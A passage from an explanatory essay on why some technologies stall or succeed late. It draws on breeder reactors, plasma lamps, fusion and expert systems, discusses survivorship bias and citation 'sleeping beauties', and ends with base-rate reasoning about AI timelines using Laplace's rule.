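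The second group is hard to define because whether a technology seems to have stalled depends partly on what people expected of it. Nuclear fission supplies about 9 percent of the world's electricity, roughly the same as solar power did in 2025. Smil counts fission as a failure because people expected much more of it. By 2010, world nuclear capacity was about a tenth of what forecasters had projected in the early 1970s, according to Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010), in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*. Solar power counts as a success because it beat expectations and is still growing fast.

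### Plasma lamps

A plasma lamp uses microwaves to heat the gas in a sealed bulb until it becomes a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost some of their electrons, and glows. The lamp has no filament or electrodes to wear out. Nikola Tesla filed a patent on a lamp without electrodes in 1894, but nobody had a practical source of microwaves until much later. In the 1990s an American company, Fusion Lighting, lit a bulb the size of a golf ball with the type of microwave generator found in kitchen ovens. The US Department of Energy tried the lamps at its Washington headquarters in 1994, when white LEDs were not yet on sale. They gave about 100 lumens per watt.

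Fusion Lighting's lamps leaked microwaves at the frequency used by Wi-Fi and cordless phones. Satellite companies asked US regulators to make the company cut these emissions by 99.9 percent. In 2001 Fusion Lighting agreed to add a metal shield that stopped 95 percent of them, but the shield also blocked some of the light.

A British company, Ceravision, later tried a different design and had the same trouble. In *How I knew the writing was on the wall*, McKenzie describes a 2014 trade show where his company's wireless LED lights stopped responding whenever Ceravision switched on its lamps nearby. Former Ceravision employees told him that the lamps were too complex and expensive, and the interference could not be fixed without losing much of the light. The lighting business went into receivership in 2020 and its parent company in 2023.

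McKenzie was a competitor, so his account may be too harsh, but his efficiency figures alone explain much of why the lamps stalled. Ceravision's lamps produced up to 100 lumens per watt in 2014, no more than Fusion Lighting's had in the 1990s, while LEDs had nearly tripled in efficiency over the previous decade.

### Fast breeder reactors

Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. A breeder reactor turns the much more common uranium-238 into plutonium and makes more plutonium than it uses. This could increase the energy from a kilogram of uranium a hundredfold. Most breeders need fast neutrons, and water slows neutrons down, so engineers cool them with liquid sodium instead. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water.

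The first breeder reactor, in Idaho, lit four light bulbs in December 1951. *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009) describes the plans that followed. In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission assumed that breeders would enter commercial use in 1984. Two years later President Nixon made the successful demonstration of a breeder by 1980 the highest priority of his energy program. The estimated cost of the demonstration plant, at Clinch River in Tennessee, rose from $699 million in 1972 to more than $4 billion in 1983, when Congress ended the project.

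Total spending on breeder reactors is uncertain. *It's time to give up on breeder reactors* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) puts it at about $100 billion worldwide. The longer report by some of the same people gives about $50 billion for the main Western programs and Japan since 1974, a figure that includes research on ordinary reactors but leaves out most of what France spent. It estimates another $12 billion for the Soviet Union and Russia.

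Breeders were meant to save uranium, but uranium turned out to be plentiful and a small part of the cost of nuclear power. At $130 per kilogram, it adds about 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. Cochran and colleagues estimate that a breeder would cost at least $1,000 more to build per kilowatt of capacity, even after mass production had made it cheaper. If capital costs 10 percent a year and the plant runs 90 percent of the time, the extra cost is:

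$100 a year / 7,884 kilowatt-hours a year ≈ 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour

Even a breeder that needed no fresh uranium would lose about a cent on every kilowatt-hour. Uranium would have to cost more than $550 per kilogram for the breeder to break even. From 1970 to 2010, it cost less than $50 per kilogram except during two price spikes.

Breeder reactors also broke down often. France's Superphénix, the only one of commercial size, produced over its lifetime less than 7 percent of the electricity it could have. After India used plutonium from its reprocessing program in a nuclear explosion in 1974, American presidents worried that breeders would spread the material for bombs.

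These sources come from critics of breeders, and the record is not uniformly bad. A second Idaho breeder operated for 30 years. Russia's BN-600 has run since 1980, though it had 14 sodium fires in its first 17 years. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the chapter on Russia in the 2010 report, rejects the report's pessimistic conclusions.

India's 500-megawatt prototype fast breeder reactor achieved its first sustained chain reaction in April 2026. According to IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026), it should have been operating in 2010, and its cost has risen from 35 billion to 82 billion rupees. The plant for reprocessing its spent fuel is now due in December 2029, fifteen years late. The Deep Dive's *India’s Fast Breeder Reactor Achieves Criticality, Advancing Three-Stage Nuclear Plan* (2026) gave September 2026 as the target for commercial operation. The project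 shows that a determined government can continue developing a stalled technology, but it hasn't made breeders cheaper.

### Supersonic airliners and hydrogen cars

Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, carried about 100 passengers across the Atlantic in three and a half hours. Its development cost rose from an estimate of about £150 million in 1962 to more than £1 billion. In the 1960s American officials expected airlines to buy around 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines.

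Concorde did what its designers had promised, but it burned about as much fuel on an Atlantic crossing as a jumbo jet with four times the seats. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which ruled out many routes. Concorde retired in 2003. The American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025. President Trump ordered regulators to lift the overland ban that June, but no supersonic airliner carries passengers in 2026.

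Hydrogen cars use a fuel cell, which combines hydrogen with oxygen to make electricity. Fuel cells worked in the Gemini spacecraft in 1965, and Toyota began selling a fuel-cell car, the Mirai, in 2014. But making and compressing hydrogen and turning it back into electricity wastes more than half of the original energy, and there are few places to refuel. Manufacturers sold about 13,000 fuel-cell vehicles worldwide in 2024, compared with about 17 million electric cars.

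### Expert systems

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. Researchers at Stanford began the first, DENDRAL, in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Their later system, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics. In a blind test published in 1979, specialists judged 65 percent of its recommendations acceptable, slightly more than they did for the best Stanford doctor in the comparison.

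The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and by 1986 the system was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan spent several hundred million dollars on its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers for logical reasoning.

People had to write every rule in an expert system, and specialists often could not explain how they reached their decisions. A new rule could also conflict with old ones. One expert system, XCON, eventually had thousands of rules, and engineers had to rewrite a large share of them each year as products changed. Expert systems could not learn from examples, so they gained little from the cheap computing and large datasets that later helped neural networks. Companies still use hand-written rules in products such as tax software, but the leading AI systems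 of 2026 learn from data.

### Fusion power

Fusion reactors are meant to release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion within two decades (Basu, 2026, *India's nuclear journey*). More than seventy years later, no commercial fusion plant exists.

Researchers measure progress with a ratio called Q:

Q = energy released by fusion / energy used to heat the fuel

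Only the National Ignition Facility in California has achieved a Q above 1. In December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules, so Q was about 1.5. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, about a hundred times the energy released. The experiment demonstrated the physics, but a power plant was still far off. By the definition used here, fusion's dormancy should arguably be counted only from 2022.

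Most other fusion projects use a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine in which magnets hold the hot plasma. For a given quality of plasma, the fusion power from each cubic meter rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. Stronger magnets allow a much smaller machine. ITER, the giant international tokamak in France, uses older superconductors. Its 2024 schedule has full fusion experiments starting in 2039.

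Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, has developed stronger magnets from newer superconductors, and its first large prototype magnet worked in 2021. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, writes that outside experts who reviewed early plans for SPARC, the company's tokamak, worried mainly about the magnets. SPARC's design calls for a Q above 10, and in August 2026 the company expected to start operating it within months. Shankland works for the company and would be expected to express confidence, but the magnet tests are real progress on a specific bottleneck.

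Investors seem to agree. Dina (2026) reports in *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn* that the company raised another $1 billion in July 2026, partly because AI needs so much electricity. If SPARC works, someone still has to build a plant that runs reliably and sells power at a competitive price, which breeder reactors never did.

### What an observer would have seen after twenty years

The table pairs three technologies that became dominant with three that stalled. A forecaster has to judge a technology while it is still dormant, so the table describes each one as it looked twenty years after an early demonstration.

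| Technology | Demonstration | Year 20 | Paying customers at year 20 | Improving measure at year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells | 1954 | 1974 | Satellites, buoys, oil platforms | Price per watt falling |
| Breeder reactors | 1951 | 1971 | Almost none without government money | None; officials assumed that costs would fall |
| LEDs | 1962 | 1982 | Makers of calculators, watches and electronic equipment | Light output rising, but no bright blue |
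| Plasma lamps | 1994 | 2014 | A few specialized uses | Efficiency stuck near 100 lumens per watt |
| Neural networks | 1958 | 1978 | None | None |
| Expert systems | 1965 | 1985 | Computer makers and other large companies | More rules, at a growing cost of upkeep |

Most informed people in the early 1970s would have bet on breeder reactors over solar power. Breeders had the president's support, programs in several countries and the largest share of the Atomic Energy Commission's civilian power budget. Solar cells were a specialty product and were far too expensive to supply the grid.

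Customers' choices would have given a better indication of each technology's prospects. Satellite builders kept buying solar cells because nothing else did the job as well. In 1956 Admiral Hyman Rickover decided to replace the sodium-cooled reactor in the US Navy submarine *Seawolf* with a water-cooled one. He called sodium-cooled reactors "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair. A group of companies led by Detroit Edison built the Fermi 1 breeder reactor, which partly melted down in 1966. It produced 3.4 percent of its potential output in 1971, and the owners then declined to buy more fuel. Since then only governments have paid for commercial-sized breeders, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center.

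Forecasters could also see that each breeder reactor was a large project, whereas solar companies could improve their cells from one small batch to the next. The 2010 breeder report lists only 19 major fast reactors in six countries over about sixty years, two of them unfinished at the time. That is a little over four doublings from the first unit, so the industry had few chances to learn from experience even if Wright's law applied.

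An observer could also have measured differences between LEDs and plasma lamps. By 2014, LEDs had matched plasma lamps in efficiency and were still improving, while plasma lamps had made no progress in about twenty years. That comparison helped only late in their development, though. In 1982, red LEDs were selling well and getting brighter, but several large companies had just failed to make a good blue one, so the sensible forecast was that LEDs would do well as indicator lamps.

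A forecaster using the same signs in AI would have wrongly favored expert systems over neural networks. At year 20, expert systems (1985) had satisfied customers and measurable savings, while neural networks (1978) had neither. The result changes if the count for neural networks starts with Fukushima's digit-reading network of 1979. Year 20 is then 1999, when banks were using neural networks to read checks and error rates on handwritten digits had been falling for years. The test is weak because a debatable starting date can reverse its result.

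Other cases weaken the pattern. Fuel cells come in small units and found their first customers in the space program, just as solar cells did, but hydrogen cars have not become widespread. Thin-film solar cells had nearly all the advantages of silicon ones but still lost to them. Fusion had a steadily improving measure of progress, the product of the plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat, which rose about ten-thousand-fold between the 1960s and the 1990s. Progress then slowed for two decades, largely because the next machine was so big and expensive.

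Three pairs would prove little even if they all agreed. A worthless sign that points to the winner in each pair only half the time will be right in all three pairs one time in eight. Someone who tries four independent worthless signs has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one that is right in all three. Solar power's success also can't be used to test small units and early customers as signs, because people learned to look for them partly by studying solar.

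An improving measure seems the most useful of the three, as long as it tracks what the technology lacks. The brightness of red LEDs did not track progress toward blue ones, and the number of rules in an expert system was little guide to whether it could handle a new problem. Customers are useful mainly because they keep work going while the technology is still bad, but they don't indicate how far it will spread.

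### Breakthroughs that MIT Technology Review picked in advance

A better sample would be technologies that someone singled out before the outcome was clear. MIT Technology Review has published a list of ten breakthrough technologies nearly every year since 2001, and *techno-optimism and the flop* (Duarte and Zhang, 2025) reviews about 240 of these technologies. Many never left the laboratory. The flops include phones with 3D interfaces (on the 2010 list), materials that instantly heal open wounds (2007) and cars that avoid accidents by communicating with each other (2015).

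In MIT Technology Review's *The Thinking Behind the 10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2017), the editors admit that they were wrong to expect social media and television to merge, but say they are more often too early than wrong. Unless a prediction has a deadline, almost any failure could be described as too early.

Duarte and Zhang suggest naming the goal each technology is meant to serve, because a rival technology may achieve it first. Project Loon, on the 2015 list, was Google's plan to bring the internet to remote areas with balloons. It shut down in 2021, and Starlink's satellites now provide much of the access Loon was meant to provide. An investor who correctly predicted that remote areas would get internet access but bet on balloons would have lost money.

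Duarte and Zhang do not count how many of the 240 choices succeeded, so their review provides no base rate. Counting would be difficult because some outcomes are still undecided and others depend on when they are judged. Brain–machine interfaces, from the 2001 list, remain experimental. Natural language processing was on the same list, and someone scoring it in 2011 might reasonably have called it a disappointment, but ChatGPT came out in 2022.

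## How survivorship bias distorts the lessons

Neural networks, LEDs, solar power and mRNA vaccines are famous because they succeeded. Studying only these four can show what they had in common, but not whether failed technologies shared those traits. The statistician Abraham Wald faced the same problem during the Second World War, when he used the damage on returning bombers to estimate which parts of the plane were most vulnerable. The returning planes had few holes in their engines because planes hit there had mostly crashed.

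### Four distortions in the record

Leaving out failures makes success look too common. Marketing studies that surveyed existing companies found that the first company to sell a new kind of product ended up with around 30 percent of the market. For *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used old publications to trace the pioneers in 50 product categories, including those that had gone out of business. Nearly half had failed, and the pioneers' average market share was about 10 percent.

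Undecided cases cause a different error. Fusion power and many other technologies still in development have neither succeeded nor failed. Leaving them out overstates the success rate if people rarely declare a dormant technology a failure, while counting them all as failures understates it, as an observer in 2005 would have done by counting neural networks as a failure.

Hindsight affects what people believe about causes. Historians now describe Isamu Akasaki's faith in gallium nitride, despite its flawed crystals, as insight, but the same faith would look like wishful thinking if the material had failed. If its rival, zinc selenide, had succeeded instead, zinc selenide's far cleaner crystals would have seemed an excellent explanation.

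Start dates are flexible too, because people choose them after they know the result. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (1962), the economist John Enos gives the fluorescent lamp a delay of 79 years, from a French physicist's experiments in 1859 to the first commercial lamps in 1938. Edmund Germer and his colleagues applied for a patent on a much more practical version in 1926, only 12 years before the commercial lamps. Historians often look for early precursors of successful technologies but rarely of failed ones, so successes tend to get earlier start dates and longer delays.

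### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, 200 technologies have been dormant for 20 years. Eventually 20 succeed and 180 never do, so the base rate of success is 10 percent. A forecaster looks for two signs that a technology will succeed. One is a group of stubborn believers who keep working on it. The other is a bottleneck that steadily eases, such as an expensive part that keeps getting cheaper.

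| Sign | Successes with the sign | Failures with the sign | Chance of success, given the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn believers | 18 of 20 (90%) | 144 of 180 (80%) | 18 of 162 (11%) |
| Steadily improving bottleneck | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 14 of 32 (44%) |

A historian who studied only the 20 successes would find believers in 90 percent of them and an improving bottleneck in 70 percent, and would probably conclude that believers matter more. But believers are almost as common among the failures, so their presence raises the chance of success by only about one percentage point, while an improving bottleneck raises it to 44 percent.

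The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(success | sign) = P(sign | success) × P(success) / P(sign)

P(success | sign) is the probability of success given that the sign is present, and P(sign) is the share of all 200 technologies that have the sign. For the improving bottleneck, P(sign) is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.16, so P(success | sign) is 0.07 / 0.16, or about 44 percent.

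The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of successes with the sign / share of failures with the sign)

The odds of success start at 1 to 9. The presence of believers multiplies them by 90/80, or 1.125, and an improving bottleneck multiplies them by 70/10, or 7. A sign that is equally common among successes and failures leaves the odds unchanged, however common it is.

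A study of successes cannot show what share of failures also had an improving bottleneck, and the forecast depends heavily on that share. If it were 40 percent instead of 10, an improving bottleneck would raise the chance of success to only 16 percent instead of 44. Hindsight can also inflate the share of successes that seem to have had one. Historians might find an improving bottleneck in 70 percent of successes only because they know where to look. If a forecaster at the time would have noticed it in 40 percent, the chance of success would be 31 percent instead of 44, even with the share of failures still at 10 percent.

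### Scientific papers that slept for years

Research papers offer a sample that includes failures, because databases record ignored papers as well as famous ones. Most papers collect citations (mentions in later papers) fastest in their first few years. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that gets almost none for years and then suddenly gets many. The term comes from van Raan's *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004). Scientists had often told van Raan that their neglected papers were ahead of their time, so he searched a database of about 20 million articles to find out how likely that was.

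He defined deep sleep as an average of at most one citation a year, not counting authors' citations of their own work. Of about a million articles published in 1988, only 48 slept deeply for ten years and then received more than 20 citations in the next four. From many such counts he derived an approximate formula:

*N* ∝ *s*^(−2.7) × *c*^(2.5) × *w*^(−6.6)

A sleeping beauty is a paper that is rarely cited for years (the sleep) and then cited often. Doubling the length of the sleep makes sleeping beauties about six times rarer, and so does halving the citations during it. Doubling the citations in the four years after the sleep makes them about a hundred times rarer. The formula behind these estimates is based on sleeps of five to ten years, so it is a poor guide to a technology that has been dormant for fifty.

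A forecaster would rather know the hazard rate, the chance that something happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. Calculating it requires a count of the papers still asleep. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) gives these counts for physics. The table shows how many sleeping papers went on to average at least five citations a year over the following five years.

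| Citations per year during the sleep | Woke after 5 years | Woke after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 of 862,401 (6 per 100,000) | 4 of 473,572 (0.8 per 100,000) |
| At most 0.5 | 466 of 1,578,310 (30 per 100,000) | 122 of 1,233,577 (10 per 100,000) |
| At most 1 | 2,355 of 2,051,175 (115 per 100,000) | 488 of 1,518,125 (32 per 100,000) |

The chance of waking falls as the sleep gets longer and deeper. The two columns cover slightly different publication years, but that can't explain differences this large.

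The hazard rate for a group of papers can fall even when each paper's chance of waking stays the same. Suppose that 20 of 100 papers are good, each with a 50 percent chance of waking in any decade, and the other 80 will never wake. Ten papers wake in the first decade, which is 10 percent of the group. Five of the remaining 90 wake in the second, or about 6 percent. The rate falls because good papers leave the group as they wake. An outsider who cannot tell which papers are good should still become more pessimistic about each remaining paper as time passes.

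The pattern in medicine is similar. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research Technological Relevance, High Scientific Impact*, found that about one in a thousand papers with few citations in the first five years became a sleeping beauty. Ten-year sleepers were about a quarter as common as five-year sleepers among papers from 1980–1984, but only an eighth as common among papers from 1998–2002. A forecaster who applied the older ratio to the newer papers would have expected about twice as many ten-year sleepers as there were.

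### Whether late recognition is rare

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that sleeping beauties are not exceptional. They studied 22 million papers and gave each a "beauty coefficient" instead of setting a minimum length of sleep:

*B* = sum over the years up to the peak of (*ℓ* − *c*) / max(1, *c*)

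Here *c* is the number of citations a paper received in a given year, and *ℓ* is the number it would have received that year if its citations had risen in a straight line from publication to their peak. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 50 in its peak year scores 225, and a paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on how substances in a solution stick to surfaces, which scientists began citing heavily around 2002.

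Ke and colleagues found no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. Scores for delayed recognition ran continuously from low to extremely high, with fewer papers at each higher level, so mild delays are common and extreme ones are very rare. Van Raan had also described a continuous range in 2004, so the two sides disagree mostly about wording.

The sample has a survivorship problem of its own. Ke and colleagues analyzed only papers with at least one citation, which excluded the most complete failures, nearly 13 million of the roughly 35 million papers in the database. Newer papers have also had less time to sleep and wake, but the overall pattern hardly changed when Ke and colleagues repeated the analysis using only papers whose citations had already peaked and dropped sharply.

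Some awakenings could be luck. Burrell (2005) points out in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* that if citations arrive at random, a few papers among millions will go from neglect to fame whatever their merit. Ke and colleagues tested two simple versions of this idea on physics papers, and neither could explain the extreme cases. When they shuffled the citations at random without letting any paper cite a later one, no paper scored above 30, whereas some real papers scored more than 1,000. A model in which already popular papers attract more citations also produced far fewer high scores than the real data.

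Luck can still determine when a neglected paper starts being cited. Van Raan's most extreme example is a 1986 physics paper by Larry Romans that had no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. Joseph Polchinski had rediscovered the effect it described, and a colleague then remembered the earlier paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. Physicists had become more interested in the subject by then, but no forecaster could have predicted that a colleague would remember Romans's work.

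The choice of definition can also decide whether a paper counts. Eugene Garfield, who founded the main citation database, named the phenomenon "delayed recognition" in a 1980 article. In *Forsaking your own*, Mir and Ausloos (2025) checked whether that article qualified. Garfield's test allowed at most 10 citations in the first decade and then required a tenfold increase by year 20. The article failed because it had 21 early citations, 16 of them Garfield's own. Van Raan's test ignores self-citations, and Mir and Ausloos call the article a clear sleeping beauty under it, with an awakening in 2007. That result is borderline, though, because the article received 20 citations in the four years after it woke, and van Raan's lowest category in 2004 began at 21.

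Garfield later became skeptical of the idea. With a colleague, he examined about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded in 2004 that scientists cite nearly all important work within three to five years.

### How far papers resemble technologies

Unlike a neglected paper, a dormant technology may need workers and equipment to survive. Citations also measure attention rather than use. By the beauty coefficient, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way to summarize data with many variables, was dormant until 2002, although statisticians had been using the method for decades by then.

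Citations in patents are closer to technology than citations in papers, and they give different results. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, found that US patents had cited only 4 percent of nearly 23 million biomedical papers. Ke also ranked papers by how late their recognition came, once using citations in patents and once using citations in other papers. Only 5 percent of the papers in the top 1 percent of the patent ranking were also in the top 1 percent of the other ranking. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that the rate at which papers gain late recognition also applies to technologies.

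Sleeping beauties seem unusually useful to inventors, but the evidence compares successful papers with all papers. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (van Raan, 2016) reports that 16 percent of sleeping beauties in physics, 23 percent in chemistry and 29 percent in engineering and computer science were cited in patents, compared with about 4 percent of papers in general. The first patent citation came 12 to 14 years after publication on average. To count as a sleeping beauty in this study, a paper needed at least 50 citations after its long sleep, while the general figure includes papers that nobody ever cited.

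Du, Li and colleagues (2019) made a fairer comparison in *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge*. They took 20,000 papers from *Science* and *Nature* with at least 200 citations each, and compared the 200 that were recognized latest with the 200 whose recognition came and went fastest. Patents cited 99 of the late papers and 70 of the fast ones. The late papers were still more likely to be cited in patents, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of four or more.

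Du and colleagues hoped that a patent citation could be an early sign that a neglected paper will later become widely cited. Their data cannot establish this, because both groups contain only papers that became widely cited. We would also need to know what share of permanently neglected papers are cited in patents. If many are, a patent citation is as weak a sign as the stubborn believers in the invented example.

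### Following technologies from year to year

The consulting firm Gartner has published a list of emerging technologies nearly every year since 1995. It places each one on the "hype cycle", a curve that rises to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs slowly to widespread use. Gartner chooses the technologies before anyone knows how they will turn out, so the lists include failures.

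Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, looked for a study of what had happened to the technologies listed in past hype cycles, found none and did his own. The opening of his article, carried by Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), describes the first list. One technology on it, object-oriented programming, became so common that programmers take it for granted, while "emergent computing" disappeared. Speech recognition seemed almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature. In a passage quoted by the writer David Gerard, Mullany concluded that the typical technology does not follow the hype cycle, and that people believe it does because their memories of how technologies emerge are biased.

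The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024 in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Some, such as cloud computing, spread without a slump. Of those that do slump, about six in ten do not recover.

That suggests a recovery rate of about 40 percent, far higher than the rate for neglected papers. But the two figures measure different things, because a technology has to attract a lot of attention to get onto Gartner's list, and most neglected papers never had any. Gartner's technologies are also mostly business computing products, which need fewer new materials and less basic research than a blue LED did.

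The 40 percent is also uncertain because the lists do not record what eventually happened to each technology. Gerard notes that some technologies vanish from one edition to the next, and that the smartphone first appeared in 2006 as already recovering, without ever having been at the peak. Gartner says that the cycle often takes three to five years and that some innovations drop out before completing it. A missing technology may have failed, become too ordinary to list or reappeared under a new name. Some that have not recovered may still do so. The Economist noted that AI had gone through slumps in the 1970s and 1990s, and a researcher who ended the study in 2000 would have counted it among the technologies that did not recover. The article also doubted AI's commercial prospects, and those doubts now look mistaken.

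Other researchers disagree about how common the cycle is. According to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), a 2020 study of 151 emerging technologies found that most go through all five stages. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that their patterns varied a lot. The results probably depend largely on how researchers classify technologies that have dropped off the list, since counting them as unfinished instead of failed makes the cycle look more reliable.

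### How long inventions take to reach the market

Studies of the time from invention to market usually include only inventions that reached the market. Enos's survey covered 46 of them, with an average delay of a little over a decade. Freon, a refrigerant, took about one year, and the fluorescent lamp took 79. These figures can help estimate how long a successful invention will take to reach the market, but not how likely an invention is to get there, because every invention in the sample did. Brian Potter's survey has the same limitation.

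Studying only successes also makes delays look shorter than they are. Suppose a survey covers inventions from 1990 that had reached the market by 2010. The longest possible delay in that sample is 20 years, because it leaves out any invention that reaches the market later, such as in 2030.

Medicine has better records, because companies need permission to test drugs in people and usually have to register their trials. Researchers can therefore start with every drug that enters human testing and count how many win approval. Roughly one in ten do, and those take about ten years from the first human trial to reach approval. But this count leaves out the far larger number of compounds that companies drop before testing them in people. For LEDs, neural networks and most other technologies, nobody has kept a comparable register of attempts.

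### Counting cases that are not finished

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for cases that are still undecided. Medical researchers use it when a study ends while some patients are still alive. If a patient has survived for at least six years, for example, they can use that fact without guessing when the patient will die. Statisticians call such a case "censored".

In another invented example, a researcher in 2026 looks at 100 technologies, 50 first demonstrated in 1986 and 50 in 2006. Five from each group took off within 20 years. Of the 45 older technologies still dormant in 2006, nine took off by 2026. The other 81 of the 100 are still dormant.

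If the researcher leaves out all the undecided cases, every remaining technology is a success. If the researcher counts them as failures, the success rate is 19 percent, which is too low because half of the technologies have had only 20 years. The Kaplan–Meier method, named after two American statisticians, calculates the share that stays dormant through each period and multiplies the results:

share still dormant after 40 years = (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 9/45) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

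Each technology counts only for the years in which someone could have seen it take off, so the newer technologies help estimate the takeoff rate only for the first 20 years. Calculated this way, the estimated chance of takeoff within 40 years is 28 percent.

Van Raan and Winnink handled time more simply, by using only papers old enough to have a complete record. A 20-year sleep followed by five years of citations takes 25 years, and their data ended in 2016, so they could use only papers published by 1992. For 30-year sleeps, they had only three years of publications and found 19 cases. This method avoids counting an unfinished sleep as a failure, but it leaves out what newer papers could have shown about their first 10 or 20 years.

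The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that cases leave the study for reasons unrelated to their prospects. That is reasonable when they leave only because the study ended, but not when researchers lose track of a technology because its developers gave up, since those technologies probably had worse prospects than the rest. A technology may also have little chance left because a rival took over the market first, as Starlink did with Google's internet balloons, even though nobody has proved the technology unworkable.

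Survival analysis also can't correct for failures that were never recorded. If a historian lists only technologies that still attracted interest after 30 years, the list will omit those abandoned after five, and the calculated success rate will be too high no matter how carefully the historian treats the undecided cases.

### What a single success can prove

Survivorship bias does not weaken every argument based on late breakthroughs. A single success, such as the blue LED, refutes the claim that decades of failure prove a technology impossible, no matter how the example was found or how many failures are missing from the list. Likewise, the 1906 paper that gained attention after 96 years disproves the claim that scientists never return to work they have ignored for half a century.

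The claim that long failure makes success unlikely is harder to refute. It allows for occasional successes, so even a long list of them does not contradict it. Testing it requires knowing how many technologies failed for equally long and never succeeded, and nobody has a good count outside fields such as drug development.

A rough idea of the odds of success is enough for some decisions. A government that funds 200 dormant technologies at $10 million each spends $2 billion. If only one in ten succeeds, the program still pays for itself as long as those 20 successes are worth more than $100 million each on average. Someone forecasting one particular technology cannot spread the risk this way, and so needs evidence that distinguishes it from the other 199.

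## What decades of waiting say about when advanced AI arrives

Researchers usually date the start of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 they had worked for 70 years without reaching human-level AI. It is still unknown whether they will. The length of the wait gives forecasters some information even before they consider what AI systems can do. How much it gives depends on assumptions that are easy to miss when a forecast is stated as a single percentage.

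### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed how to estimate an unknown chance from a run of successes and failures. Treat each year as a trial with the same chance of success as every other year. Nobody knows that chance, so assume at the start that every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is:

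*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

For human-level AI, *n* is 70, so the chance in the next 10 years is 10/81, or about 12 percent. The chance in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4 percent. After ten years without success, it would have been 1/12, or 8 percent. The hazard rate falls because a long wait is evidence that the yearly chance was low all along.

The answer also depends on when the count begins. Starting from the model neuron of 1943 gives an 11 percent chance of advanced AI in the next ten years, while starting from the ImageNet result of 2012 gives 40 percent. The later date is defensible because researchers before then lacked the computing power to make a serious attempt, but forecasters can get almost any answer by choosing the start date.

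Laplace's rule also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of human-level AI within a year. Even the optimistic organizers of the Dartmouth workshop hoped only for a significant advance on some of the problems in one summer.

### If the goal might be unreachable

Under Laplace's rule, success is certain if people keep trying for long enough. A skeptic would want to allow for the possibility that the goal is out of reach. Suppose there are even odds that human-level AI is reachable, and that if it is, the hazard rate is 2 percent a year. The chance of 60 empty years is then 0.98^60, or about 30 percent, if the goal is reachable, and 100 percent if it is not. By Bayes' rule:

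P(reachable | 60 empty years) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 23 percent

The chance of success in the following ten years is only about 4 percent, because the goal has to be reachable and the breakthrough has to come in that decade. A higher hazard rate does not necessarily raise this figure:

| Hazard rate if reachable | Chance that it is reachable, after 60 empty years | Chance of success in the following ten years |
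|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 43% | 2.1% |
| 2% a year | 23% | 4.2% |
| 5% a year | 4% | 1.8% |

The longer people expected advanced AI to take, the less the decades of waiting should discourage them.

The result depends heavily on starting at even odds. Human brains are physical objects that already do everything human-level AI would have to do, which is a good reason to start well above 50 percent. A forecaster who starts at 95 percent is still at 85 percent after 60 years without success, and should expect a 16 percent chance of success in the next ten.

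A constant hazard rate is harder to defend, because the true rate may be close to zero while a bottleneck remains and can jump when the bottleneck clears. In 2011, a year before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, the same model would have given neural networks about a 26 percent chance of ever working, counting from the perceptron of 1958.

### Counting effort instead of years

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to fix these models without using any evidence about how close AI was to the goal. His *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) forecast when computer programs would do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the framework as a series of trials, each of which either produces such a program or does not.

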